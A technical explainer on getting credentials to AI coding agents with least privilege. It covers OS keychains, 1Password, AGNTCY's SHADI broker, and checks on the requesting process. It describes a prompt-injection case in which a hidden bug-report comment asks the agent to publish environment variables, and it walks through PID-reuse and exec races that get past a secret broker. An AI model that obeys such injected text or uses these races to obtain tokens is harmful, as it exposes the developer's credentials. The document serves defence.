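# Least-privilege secret delivery to AI agents: keychains, process-scoped delivery and explicit disclosure

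## Credentials, processes and AI agents: the basic concepts

Least-privilege secret delivery is the practice of giving a secret only to the program that needs it, and only for the task at hand. A secret, or credential, is a value such as a password, API key or access token that lets its holder act on a service. The practice is much older than AI agents, but agents make it harder because they need credentials to do useful work and also read a lot of text written by strangers, some of whom want to steal those credentials.

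An AI agent is a program that sends text to a language model and carries out the actions, known as tool calls, specified in the model's reply. A tool call may read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The agent adds the result to the text, sends everything back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends.

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project hosted on GitHub and then open a pull request, which is a proposal that the project's maintainers merge a set of changes. The agent edits some files and runs the project's tests. It then runs git, the version-control program, to upload the changes, and curl, a command-line tool for web requests, to open the pull request. GitHub doesn't let anonymous users do either, so some program on the developer's machine has to present a token, a string of random characters that GitHub issued to the developer, and somebody has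 to decide which program gets it.

### Three places the token can reach

"The agent has the token" can mean three things, some much more dangerous than others.

It can mean that the token is in the model context, the text that the model reads at each step. The context includes the developer's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of every command so far. Once the token is there, the model can copy it into anything it writes later, such as a commit message or the public description of the pull request. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the token has also left the machine, and many agent programs save a transcript to disk. The token can easily enter the context when the developer pastes it into the request, or when the agent opens a configuration file that contains it or runs `printenv`, a command that lists the settings of the current session.

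It can also mean that the agent process holds the token. A process is a running program with its own memory, and the agent process is the one that exchanges text with the model and carries out the tool calls. Fixed code in that process can attach the token to a request and show the model only GitHub's answer, so the model never reads the token. This is safer, but the protection is fragile because if the same process lets the model run any command, one tool call is enough to move the token into the context.

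A program that the agent has started may also hold the token. Git, curl, the test runner and the package installer are all child processes of the agent. A token that only curl holds is in neither the agent's memory nor the context, unless curl prints it. But the test runner executes the project's code and every library the project depends on, and none of that code needs to connect to GitHub.

### Environment variables and bearer tokens

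In practice the token often reaches all three places because developers usually supply it through an environment variable, a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts. Many tools look for a GitHub token in a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so a developer sets that variable and launches the agent. When a process starts a child, the child normally receives a copy of the whole environment and passes a copy to its own children. A child cannot change its parent's variables. A parent can pass on fewer variables, but only if its programmer arranges it. Otherwise git and curl get the token, and so do the test runner, the package installer and any script the installer runs, even though nobody decided that they should.

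A stray copy of a GitHub token is dangerous because the token is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it. The sender puts the token in the header of a web request, and GitHub checks whether it is valid and what it permits but requires no further proof of who is sending it. Anyone who obtains a copy can therefore use it from anywhere, with the same access as the developer.

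A bearer token does the same job as a capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket whose presentation proves that the presenter may use a certain object. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes systems in which one component can pass a capability to another only along an existing connection, so a designer can confine a component by leaving the connection out. Bearer tokens lack this protection because they are plain text, and anything that can carry a few dozen characters can carry one, including a log file, a comment on a web page and the output of a language model.

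### Least privilege and ambient authority

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the principle of least privilege its standard form: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They argued that a narrow grant limits the damage from an accident or error and, when somebody misuses a privilege, leaves fewer programs to investigate. If the pull-request token leaks and only git and curl ever received it, an investigator has two programs to examine. If the token was in the environment, the list includes everything the agent ran that afternoon, including install scripts that may no longer be on the disk.

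The principle of least privilege applies to what the token permits as well as to who holds it. Uploading a branch and opening a pull request require write access to one repository. A general-purpose token that covers every private repository the developer can reach grants far more access than that.

Agents make "what the job requires" harder to determine, because the developer states a goal and the agent works out the steps. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. They look for a plan π that reaches the goal at an acceptable quality and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the permissions the plan needs, A(π), all lie within those already granted, G. In the running example, one plan corrects a source file and opens the pull request. Another also rewrites the configuration of the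 project's automated tests on GitHub, which requires an extra permission. Someone who saw only the second plan would wrongly conclude that the task itself needs a broader token. The developer usually issues the token before the agent has settled on a plan, and the easy way to avoid an interruption is to grant too much. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request, which is sensible but requires some of the developer's attention.

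The usual obstacle to all this is ambient authority, which is any power a process has simply because of the account or environment it runs in, without having to specify which permission it is using. On an ordinary laptop, every program the developer starts runs under the developer's account and can open the developer's files. Miller and colleagues trace this to access control lists, which record who may use each file. These lists become unmanageable if the "who" changes every few seconds, so in practice they name user accounts rather than individual running programs. Phone operating systems have since given each app its own identity, but a command-line agent on a laptop typically still runs as its user. A token in an environment variable is also ambient. If a library in the test suite looks for `GITHUB_TOKEN` when it contacts GitHub, it acts with the developer's authority without anyone having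 to grant it.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program with ambient authority can do harm on behalf of someone who lacks the authority to do it directly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

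Every check in this story worked as its designers intended. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one applied to which file. He rejects having the compiler refuse the billing file by name, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have to revise the compiler for each new one. The engineers did add a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it took fourteen "ands" and "ors". He proposes capabilities instead. The user gives the compiler a capability, which both identifies the output file and permits writing to it, so the compiler has no file name to misinterpret. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, gives a version for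 Unix-like systems, in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

The coding agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the developer's token, but its instructions come partly from the developer and partly from whatever it reads. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them. Suppose a stranger adds a comment to the bug report on GitHub that is invisible in a web browser but included in the text the agent receives. In it, the stranger asks the agent to list all environment variables in the pull request's description, "to help with debugging". The model receives the developer's request and the stranger's comment as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which person is entitled to give orders.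 If the model complies, the agent publishes the token under the developer's name.

This breaks Zhou and Zhang's rule that information may influence a decision without granting authority. The agent can properly use the bug report to learn which function crashes, but the report should not determine where the token goes. The rule is hard to enforce from inside the model, because the attacker is manipulating how the model reads the text. A filter that searches the agent's output for the token has the problem Hardy found with the list of forbidden file names, because the attacker can use the injected text to request the token backwards or in an encoding the filter's programmer did not anticipate.

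*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's paper to AI agents and predicts confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". If anything, the comparison understates the problem. Hardy's attacker controlled one file name, and the compiler otherwise did what its code specified, whereas injected text can give an agent an entirely new task.

### Two risks, two kinds of control

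AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for AI agents, distinguishes two kinds of failure in its *Security Notes*. In wrong-process disclosure, a secret reaches a process that was never meant to use it, as when a test runner inherits a token. A malicious library in the test suite can then read the token and send it away, without anyone having to deceive a language model. In prompt-injection misuse, every process that held the token was supposed to hold it, but an attacker has tricked the agent into publishing it.

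Checking the requesting process can prevent wrong-process disclosure. Before releasing the token, a trusted program can verify that the requester is curl and refuse the test runner. The same check does not prevent prompt-injection misuse by an approved agent, because the agent rightly passes it. In that case, the issue is whether a process that takes direction from a language model should receive a readable secret at all. AGNTCY advises that it mostly should not, and that disclosure is better suited to deterministic or tightly scoped tools. The project also concedes that its current policy framework mainly improves protection against wrong-process disclosure.

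An agent that never sees the token can still misuse it if the agent controls what curl sends. For example, it may open a pull request that the developer never wanted. An attacker who exploits this can cause one or more unwanted actions but does not obtain the token for use elsewhere.

### SHADI and the modes of delivery

AGNTCY's own attempt at these controls is SHADI (Secure Host for Agentic AI Dynamic Instantiation), an open-source runtime that launches an agent inside restrictions an operator has written beforehand. Its reference implementation is in the programming language Rust. According to AGNTCY's *Architecture*, SHADI settles the policy before the agent process starts, so the agent cannot rewrite it from inside the session. Cisco released AGNTCY as open source in March 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took it in that July, with Cisco,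 Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat as formative members. That backing is for AGNTCY as a whole, and the announcement does not mention SHADI. SHADI is at an early stage, and AGNTCY's document on its sandbox is titled *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)*, for minimum viable product, a first version with only the essentials. SHADI does not try to protect secrets from a compromised operating system. AGNTCY's table of threats marks several others, such as the theft of stored secrets, as "Blocked", but these are the project's own assessments, published without test results.

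AGNTCY's *SHADI Overview* distinguishes three modes of delivery. Explicit disclosure gives the agent process the secret in readable form, usually as an environment variable. Process-scoped delivery, which AGNTCY calls trusted delivery, releases the secret once, directly to one named and checked program. Delegated delivery releases it to a checked child process, and the parent agent never receives it. One of AGNTCY's sample policies delivers a GitHub token to curl this way.

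In a further arrangement, mediated use, a trusted component keeps the secret. It performs the authenticated action or adds the credential to a request, and gives the agent only the result. AGNTCY recommends mediated use for high-value credentials. Among SHADI's action-based rules, however, AGNTCY describes delegated delivery as the secure path implemented today, and only on Unix and macOS.

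## How keychains store secrets and decide who may read them

SHADI's three modes differ in which process receives a secret, but in all of them SHADI first reads the secret from a store. On a developer's laptop, the store is usually a keychain, a service that encrypts secrets on disk and controls who may read them. macOS, Windows and most Linux desktops include one, and password managers such as 1Password do a similar job.

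Without a keychain, the developer's GitHub token often sits in a configuration file as readable text, and anyone who copies the file has the token. A copied keychain is much less useful to a thief because its secrets are encrypted. Apple's *Keychain data protection* describes a database in which one key encrypts the items' searchable details and a separate key for each item encrypts its secret. Decrypting a secret there always requires the Secure Enclave, a security processor built into Apple hardware. An Apple engineer told developers that keychains are meant to protect secrets when a laptop is stolen, and that they cannot hide anything from the user, because the secrets belong to the user. That rule is reasonable for people, but an agent on a laptop normally runs under the user's account, so a keychain may not hide secrets from the agent either.

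### One read, step by step

When a program needs the GitHub token to upload the developer's changes, it requests the item from the keychain by name, or by labels such as the website and the account. If the keychain is locked, it prompts the developer for a password. Many desktops unlock the keychain at login, so the developer rarely notices this step. The keychain then checks the program against the access rule and may prompt the developer to approve the request. If access is allowed, the keychain decrypts the token and passes it to the program, which now holds it in memory as plain text.

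The main platforms differ most in how they decide who may read a secret. Some check which program is requesting it, while others check only which user account the program runs under.

### macOS: a list of trusted programs

macOS has two keychains, an older one that keeps its data in ordinary files and a newer one that came from the iPhone. In the older keychain, each item has an access control list. As Apple's *Access Control Lists* explains, an entry in the list pairs certain operations with the apps trusted to carry them out. If no entry covers the operation, macOS refuses the request. If an entry covers it and includes the requesting app, macOS grants access silently. Otherwise it asks the user, who can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow, and the last choice adds the app to the list. According to Apple's *SecAccess.h*, part of the keychain's published source code, the list initially contains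 only the app that created the item.

macOS recognises an app by its code signature, a cryptographic seal that the app's developer applies to it. Kiehtreiber (2008), in *Assigning Your Application an Identity with Code Signing*, showed developers how a signature lets the keychain recognise an app even after an update, without prompting the user again. Apple later added a second check, the partition list. Quinn, in *Login Keychain Access Autmation*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, explains that the keychain's own editing app is not aware of partition lists and that programmers have no public interface for changing them. A developer can therefore add a program to an item's access list and still get prompts.

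This is the strictest default among the three desktop systems, and it would stop the test runner from reading a token that another app had saved. But macOS checks only the process that makes the request, not whoever started it. macOS includes a command-line tool, `security`, that can fetch a keychain item and print it. When the coding agent runs `security`, macOS checks the tool's access, not the agent's. If the developer once clicked Always Allow for `security`, or used it to create the item, every program that can run `security` can read the token without a prompt.

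Common Agent Runtime's *car-secrets*, a library that stores secrets for agents, reaches the macOS keychain through `/usr/bin/security`. By default, macOS lets the tool that created an item read it. Any program that calls `security` can therefore read the item too, which makes the tool a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

The newer keychain replaces the lists with access groups. An app may read an item only if its code signature places it in the right group, and only apps from the same developer can share a group. This would avoid the problem with `security`, but Apple's *TN3137*, a technical note on the two keychains, explains that a program needs a profile from Apple, embedded in an app-like bundle, to join a group. Command-line tools normally lack such a bundle, though a programmer can wrap a tool in a dummy one. Background services that run outside a user's login can't use the newer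 keychain. Most coding agents and the tools they call are command-line programs, so they tend to use the older keychain, which can't protect items with a fingerprint and which Apple describes as on the road to deprecation.

### Windows: the user's account

Windows offers programs an encryption service called the Data Protection API, or DPAPI. A program passes in a token and gets back an encrypted block of data, which it must store itself. To read the token later, it passes the block back. Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* (2001) gives the details for Windows XP. Windows generated a master secret of 512 random bits, encrypted it with a key derived from the user's logon password, and saved it in the user's profile. For each block, it derived a new key from the master secret and some random data, which it stored in the block so that it could derive the key again.

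The cryptography protects data on a stolen disk as long as the password is strong, but the access rule is much looser. Microsoft's current reference page, *CryptProtectData function (dpapi.h)*, states that typically only a user with the same logon credential can decrypt the data, usually on the same computer, and it places no condition on which program does so. Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data so that it can be decrypted only* (2024) confirms that any process running within the same scope, which usually means the same user, can decrypt the data. A programmer can also choose a machine-wide scope, which lets every user of the computer decrypt it.

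DPAPI has two optional defences against other programs run by the same user. An application can supply an extra secret when it encrypts and again when it decrypts, but it must store that secret somewhere, and Microsoft warns that an attacker could read it from an unprotected file. An application can also have Windows ask the user for an additional password, which is an effective barrier but requires a person at the keyboard.

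Credential Manager, the Windows store for saved logins, also grants access by user rather than by program. A program calls `CredRead` to read an entry from the current logon session's credential set. Microsoft lists three specific errors for a failed read: no such credential, no such logon session and an invalid flag. None of them is for a program that lacks permission to read the entry. According to Microsoft's *CredEnumerateA function (wincred.h)*, a related function returns all the credentials in the set if the caller specifies no filter. A malicious library in the developer's test suite could therefore read the GitHub token without knowing the name of its entry.

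### Linux: an unlocked session

Linux desktops share an interface called the Secret Service, which GNOME and KDE developers designed so that applications could store secrets the same way on both. *Secret Service API Draft* (Walter and Leupold, 2026) groups secrets into collections and lets a service unlock a whole collection at once. The service may unlock it for one application only or for all of them. The draft "does not mandate any form of access control", so the protection depends on which service the user has installed. The labels that programs search by, such as a website's name, are probably unencrypted on disk.

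GNOME Keyring is one such service. GNOME says it is meant to protect secrets from someone who steals the computer, copies the disk or logs in as another ordinary user. It does not aim to protect one program from another in the same session, and GNOME calls pretending to do so "security theater". Meaningful protection between programs would require signed applications and a separate security context for each app, and GNOME says the free desktop was not built with those in mind.

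Others consider this behaviour a vulnerability. In *secret service*, the documentation of a Java library for this interface, swiesend warns that once the keyring is unlocked, other applications can easily read any secret in it, and that logging in unlocks the default collection. The public register of vulnerabilities lists the behaviour as CVE-2018-19358, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. GNOME and swiesend agree on how the keyring behaves but disagree about whether it was ever meant to offer more protection.

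GNOME argues that an attacker who can already run programs as the user has many other ways to get the secret. Whether that argument is right hardly matters for an agent. Before agents, the attacker first had to install something on the machine. A coding agent already runs commands as the user, and a stranger can use prompt injection to make it look up the user's GitHub token with one short command. The request comes from the right account in an unlocked session, so a rule that checks only the user would allow it.

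### 1Password: approval for a terminal

1Password, a commercial password manager, requires the user to approve with a fingerprint or a password before its app gives secrets to its command-line tool, `op`. The approval ends when the tool has been idle for ten minutes, when twelve hours have passed, or when the app locks, whichever comes first.

An approval covers more than the original request. The dialog shows an account and a process, such as "Terminal", but not the item `op` will read. 1Password says that after one approval, any later `op` command in the same terminal window can use the account without another approval. On macOS and Linux, this includes commands in shells started inside that window, while Windows requires separate approval for those shells. So if a developer starts an agent in a terminal and approves one read of the GitHub token, the agent may be able to read the developer's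 bank password a minute later, provided its command runs in the same terminal session. The agent can also keep the approval from expiring by calling `op` every few minutes.

felix_scheinost raised this concern in a 1Password forum post, *Security questions about biometric CLI authentication*, asking about a script that makes a legitimate call first and a malicious one later. The reply suggested running `op signout` immediately after each use to cancel the approval. This works if the developer remembers to do it and the malicious call doesn't come before the signout.

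The 1Password app verifies that it is talking to the real `op` by checking a code signature on macOS and Windows, and on Linux by checking that the process belongs to a special group. This stops an impostor, but the real `op` will run for anyone in the approved terminal, which is the same problem as with `security`. macOS 27 added a permission that can block a terminal app from accessing 1Password's data, but 1Password tells users to grant that permission to the terminal, where the agent runs.

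1Password uses a narrower rule in its integration with Anthropic's Claude. It accepts requests only from a verified partner application and gives each agent session its own identity. 1Password can therefore tell agents apart, which is not possible when approval covers a terminal window.

### SHADI's stores and its gate on reads

SHADI relies on these same stores. AGNTCY lists the Keychain on Apple systems, DPAPI on Windows, the Secret Service on Linux and a similar keystore on Android. Most of this support is recent. In *feat(agent_secrets): add 1Password as optional secret store backend*, a change the project adopted in March 2026, muscariello (2026) wrote that SHADI then supported only the macOS Keychain and had a placeholder that did nothing on other systems. The change added 1Password as an alternative. SHADI runs `op` for each operation and saves every secret as a note in a vault, 1Password's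 term for a separate collection of items.

SHADI adds its own access control on top of the store. AGNTCY's *API and Integration Guide* describes a session object with a `verified` field, and SHADI's library reads or writes secrets only when that field is true. The application is supposed to set the field only after checking a cryptographic proof of the agent's identity. But the application supplies this check, and the guide's examples leave it out. The Python example uses a one-line function that returns "true" for every caller, and the Rust program sets `verified` to true itself before reading the secret.

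These are only examples, and AGNTCY tells developers to replace them. Still, the check runs inside the application that requests the secret, and SHADI's Rust and Python interfaces share one store. A script that the agent writes could load the same library, install its own check that always succeeds and ask for the same item by name. Only the operating system's own rule would then restrict access. AGNTCY lists unverified access to secrets as "Blocked", but its warning that a `verified` field set locally by a program does not authenticate an application is more accurate. The gate can catch mistakes in a well-behaved program. To stop a hostile one, SHADI has to examine the requesting executable from outside, which it does when it launches a program.

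### The first credential

A server often has no screen and nobody logged in to approve a prompt. A program there has to present its own credential to open the store, and the bootstrap problem is that this credential can't be kept in the store itself.

1Password offers service accounts, which are identities for software, each with its own token. It advises developers to create a vault for the agent's secrets and a token that can only read that vault. If the token leaks, the attacker gets the contents of one vault rather than a person's whole account, and 1Password's log shows which service account read what. The token is still a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it, and it has to be somewhere on the machine.

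Nous Research's *1Password*, a guide for the company's Hermes agent, recommends keeping the service-account token in `~/.hermes/.env`, a plain text file. Each time Hermes starts, it reads the token, uses `op` to fetch the keys for its model providers and places them in its own environment. This replaces several plaintext keys with one plaintext token that can fetch them all, but the developer can now change a key in one place or cut off a lost machine by revoking its token.

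Hermes also removes the token from the environment of every process that the agent and its tools start. This blocks the easiest way to get the token, which is to run a command that prints the environment. But the token file remains, and file permissions alone don't stop a command that runs under the same account from opening it. Unless the developer switches caching off, Hermes also saves the fetched keys to a file and reuses them for five minutes, which puts secrets back on the disk after the developer moved them off it. If 1Password is unavailable, Hermes continues with any keys still in the old `.env` file, so the developer needs to delete those too.

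SHADI's 1Password backend has the same dependency. AGNTCY expects the operator of an unattended machine to put the service-account token in an environment variable, which `op` reads directly. muscariello found that `op` still hung in background processes without a terminal, so the project's demonstration scripts read all the secrets and copied them into environment variables before the sandbox started.

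A cloud provider already knows which workload it is running, so it can give an agent access to secrets without a token file that a thief could copy. Google Cloud's *Manage secrets for external services in Agent Development Kit* tells the operator to give the agent's cloud identity permission to read the secret store. The agent's code then fetches a secret just before it calls an outside tool, without sending the secret to the language model. However, the provider identifies only the agent as a whole, so this method cannot distinguish the agent's proper code from an injected command that can use the same identity.

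### After the read

Once a program has a secret in plain text, the keychain's encryption at rest and access rules no longer protect that copy. The keychain cannot stop the program from writing the secret to a log, passing it to a child process or printing it where the model will read it.

Careful programming can shorten the time a secret is exposed in memory. SHADI wraps each secret in a container that overwrites its memory when the program has finished with it. But the Rust example in AGNTCY's guide immediately copies the secret into an ordinary list of bytes, which the container does not erase. Any program that uses a GitHub token must eventually do something similar, because it has to send GitHub the actual characters.

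Locking the keychain does not remove a token from a process that has already read it. When the 1Password app locks, a process that is already running can finish its task, and the app has no control over any copy the process has made. If the developer suspects that the agent has leaked the GitHub token, they have to revoke it at GitHub, because deleting it from the keychain leaves the leaked copy valid.

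## Checking which process is asking before a secret is released

On a typical Windows or Linux desktop, the keychain gives the developer's GitHub token to any program that runs under the developer's account. A trusted process called a broker can apply a narrower rule by reading the secret from the store and releasing it only after checking the program that requested it.

### The release rule

AGNTCY describes SHADI's checks in prose. Written as a formula, they allow the broker to release a secret s to a process P for an action a only if

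allowed(P, s, a) ∧ path(P) = p ∧ (h unset ∨ hash(P) = h) ∧ nonce(P) = n ∧ ¬released(s)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The operator's policy supplies p, the location of the approved program's file, and optionally h, the file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. SHADI generates n, a nonce, which is a random value valid for one launch. The term ¬released(s) holds until the broker has released s once.

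The policy term, allowed(P, s, a), separates permission to read a secret from permission to have it used. In AGNTCY's sample policy, `secops-agent` may have a GitHub token delivered to `/usr/bin/curl`, but no rule lets the agent read the token. If the agent asks to read it, the broker should refuse, even though the agent is genuine and SHADI launched it.

Because SHADI compares the full path, the path term excludes every program at a different location, including the test runner, the package installer and a fake `curl` in the project's own folder. One policy file can therefore hold the secrets of several agents without exposing every secret to every agent.

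Checking a file's path does not verify its contents. The sample policy places `secops-agent` in the user's home directory, where any program running as that user outside the sandbox can normally overwrite it. The hash term detects the replacement, but only if the operator has set a hash. AGNTCY documents this option for child programs and for direct delivery on Windows, where it says the purpose is to avoid "path-only trust".

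The nonce excludes a genuine copy of the approved program that somebody else has started. In 2025, for example, malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, ran AI command-line tools already on developers' machines to search for secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 machines. An AI tool started this way has the right path and hash, but it doesn't have a nonce from a SHADI launch.

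The nonce offers much less protection between processes in the same launch. SHADI passes it in an environment variable, and in delegated delivery the agent receives it before starting the child process. Child processes normally inherit the environment, so a malicious install script that the agent runs probably has the nonce too. Only the path and the hash can then distinguish the script from curl.

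Releasing the secret only once blocks a second request, such as one from an attacker who recorded the first. If the attacker requests the secret first, curl can't get it and fails, so the developer at least has a sign that something is wrong.

AGNTCY describes the full set of checks only for Unix-like systems, including macOS. On Windows, SHADI passes the secret directly to the program it launches, through a connection that the program inherits.

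### Who is at the other end of the socket

To evaluate the path and hash terms, the broker must identify the program that P is running. It relies on the kernel for this, because a malicious program could give a false name. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which starts every process and carries messages between processes.

On Unix-like systems, programs usually reach a broker through a Unix domain socket, which connects only processes on the same machine. On Linux, the broker can obtain the process ID, user ID and group ID of whoever connected. Domus Docs' *Credential Passing (SO_PEERCRED)*, a set of technical notes, calls all three numbers unforgeable because the kernel fills them in from its own records. The standard library of the programming language Rust also obtains a process ID on Apple systems, but only the user and group IDs on FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD. Those two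 IDs are little help on a developer's laptop, where curl and the test runner share both.

A broker on Linux can use the process ID to look up the program file in `/proc`, a directory where the kernel publishes details of each process, and compare that file with the rule. This check can go wrong because the kernel reuses a process's ID after the process ends.

Suppose a malicious install script runs as process 4812. When it connects to the broker, the kernel supplies the correct ID numbers for it, including 4812. Before sending a request, the script starts a helper that inherits the open connection. The script then exits. The helper starts short-lived processes until the kernel gives the number 4812 to a real copy of curl, then sends the request with the nonce it inherited. A naive broker looks up process 4812, finds `/usr/bin/curl` and sends the token down the connection to the helper.

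One defence is to record the process's start time as well as its process ID. *ProcessStartTimeHelper.cs*, a file in Microsoft's Aspire development toolkit, does this for programs that monitor other processes and must not confuse an old process with a new one. Comparing start times is tricky because two programs on Linux can calculate slightly different start times for the same process, and older parts of Aspire allow for this difference. SPIRE, an identity system used mainly on servers, opens the process's entry in `/proc` as soon as a connection arrives, keeps it open, and compares start times before relying on the information it finds.

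Checking start times does not catch a process that changes its own program, because on Unix-like systems a process keeps its ID and start time when it calls `exec` to load a different program. The install script can therefore connect, leave a copy of the connection with a helper and replace itself with curl, without waiting for its process ID to be reused.

Linux offers process handles, known as pidfds, which keep referring to the same process even if its ID is later reused. A handle stays valid after `exec`, though, so the broker can't tell from it that the process has loaded a new program. On macOS, an audit token combines the process ID with a version number that also changes when the process loads a new program. This makes the audit token the stronger identifier, provided that the broker checks the token the kernel attached to the request instead of looking one up afterwards.

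AGNTCY lists peer-process verification among SHADI's protections but doesn't specify which identifier SHADI checks or when it checks it. The protection depends heavily on both, so anyone who plans to rely on the broker should check the source code.

SPIFFE, the open standard that SPIRE implements, has more explicit rules in its draft Broker API. This API lets a trusted component obtain an identity for another process by giving that process's ID. The server must verify independently that the process exists. When the process ends, the server must stop sending credentials and the component must delete what it received. The component must not send a process ID to another machine, where the same number could belong to an unrelated program. SPIFFE classifies this draft as incubating, while its older Workload API is stable.

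### Checks that go out of date

The trick with process 4812 is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. The hash term is open to the same kind of attack. nono, a program that launches other programs in a sandbox, finds an executable's real path, opens the file and calculates its hash. If a launcher does this and then starts the program by its path, an attacker with write access can swap the file in between. The launcher can avoid the race by running the file it has already opened or keeping the file where the attacker cannot write. Santa, a macOS security tool, addresses a similar gap. According to North Pole Security's *sandbox rules*, it confirms that the program it is about to allow is the one it set up the sandbox for.

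SHADI's broker narrows another gap of this kind. If an approved program inherits an open connection that already contains the secret, it can call `exec` before reading it, and the new program can then read the secret. With a broker, the process has to request the secret, so SHADI can check which program is running at that moment. AGNTCY says this "reduces relay risk", but some risk remains because the approved program can pass the secret to anyone once it has it in memory.

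*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and identifies four recurring faults, one of which is authorization that a system checks once and then trusts forever. It cites a real case from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which before version 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Only two of the 39 papers deal mainly with races between a check and the action that relies on it. In one of them, which tested agents on 66 tasks, combining several defences reduced the share of runs containing such a race from 12% to 8%. Both papers concern agents that act on outdated files or web pages, so they don't measure how often an attack on a secret broker would succeed.

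### When the program is an interpreter

All of these checks identify the file that a process is running. Many agents are scripts written in Python or JavaScript, which the operating system can run only through an interpreter, such as Python or Node. A broker that looks up such an agent's process therefore finds the interpreter, not the agent's script.

In one of its examples, AGNTCY launches an agent with `uv run your_agent.py`. The program uv prepares a Python project and then starts Python, which runs `your_agent.py`. A rule that approves uv also approves `uv run steal_token.py`, even if the rule checks uv's hash, because the uv executable is the same in both cases.

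That example puts the secret in an environment variable, which Python receives from uv. With a broker, Python makes the request itself, so its path does not match a rule written for uv. The operator has to approve Python instead, which on many developers' machines also runs the project's tests. The test runner can then get the token that the rule was supposed to keep from it.

Python projects often have their own virtual environment, a folder with its own libraries and what looks like its own copy of Python. On Unix-like systems, that copy is commonly a link to one shared interpreter. If the broker follows the link before comparing paths, as it should to guard against misleading links, the interpreter path may be the same for every project on the machine.

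The broker could also read the process's command line, which normally includes the script's name. But a process can change its own command line on Linux, and a script's contents can change while its name stays the same. Hashing the script would be better, but to be useful, the hash would also have to cover every library the script loads, and an environment variable such as `PYTHONPATH` can make Python load libraries from a different location.

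SHADI's nonce limits the damage that outside processes can do. The operator chooses the full command that SHADI launches, including the script, and a Python process outside that launch has no nonce. The remaining risk comes from the programs that the agent starts, and a coding agent does most of its work by running such programs.

A developer can package the agent, its interpreter and its libraries as one executable, so that a hash covers the agent's code as well. The hash no longer covers everything the agent runs once it loads a plugin or runs Python that the model has just written. It is usually simpler to give the secret to a small compiled program with one job, so that the interpreter never has to be approved to receive it.

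### Path, hash or signature

A path rule needs almost no maintenance, because an update normally puts the new version in the same place. Its strength depends on who can write there. On a Mac, `/usr/bin/curl` is in a directory that macOS protects even from administrators, so the path is good evidence of what the file contains. A path in the developer's home directory is weak evidence. Some package managers make path rules harder to maintain. Homebrew, which many Mac developers use, keeps each program in a folder named after its version and puts a link to it in a fixed place. An operator who writes the real path into a rule has to edit the rule after every update.

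A hash is the strictest of these checks and takes the most work to maintain. Each update changes the hash, so somebody has to decide that the new file is trustworthy, calculate its hash and edit the policy. Until then, the broker refuses the updated program. Some coding agents get new versions several times a week, and an operator will be tempted to write a script that automatically approves the hash of whatever file is there, which reduces the check to a path check. A hash also covers only one file, so it does not detect a malicious shared library or a changed configuration file.

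A code signature identifies the publisher, so a rule based on one can keep working after the program is updated. North Pole Security's Santa lets users identify an exact file by its hash or by its CDHash, a hash that Apple's signing system calculates over the program's code. Users can also choose a signing ID, which covers one application across its versions, or a team ID, which covers everything from one developer. However, an old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to install and exploit it. On Linux, distributions generally sign packages instead of individual program files, so a broker has little to check once the program is installed.

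SHADI's documented rules use a path and an optional hash. The path is enough for a system program in a protected directory. The hash is most useful for a small helper that rarely changes, such as a wrapper that only opens pull requests. For a large agent that updates itself, a signature would be more practical than either, provided the agent is a signed program rather than a script.

### SHADI's keys identify an agent by name

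SHADI also gives each agent a pair of cryptographic keys, which identifies the agent without depending on files. The agent signs messages with the private key, and others verify the signatures with the public key. SHADI derives each pair from the human owner's key, so the owner can create many agents from that one key.

The calculation uses HKDF-SHA256, a standard method for deriving several keys from one secret. AGNTCY sets its inputs to the human's key material K, the fixed text `shadi-agent-derive` as a salt, and the agent's name. In outline:

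R = HMAC(salt, K)

seed = HMAC(R, name ‖ 1)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, here as its first input, and ‖ joins the name to a single byte with the value 1. Each HMAC-SHA256 output is 32 bytes, the length of the seed for an Ed25519 private key, a common type of signing key. SHADI then derives the public key and writes it as a `did:key`, an identifier that contains the public key.

The same human key and the same name always produce the same agent key, while a different name produces an apparently unrelated one. A thief who steals one agent's key therefore cannot work back to the human's key or to other agents' keys, but anyone who steals the human's key material can calculate every agent's key. Because the salt is fixed, an owner who needs to replace a stolen agent key has to rename the agent or change the root.

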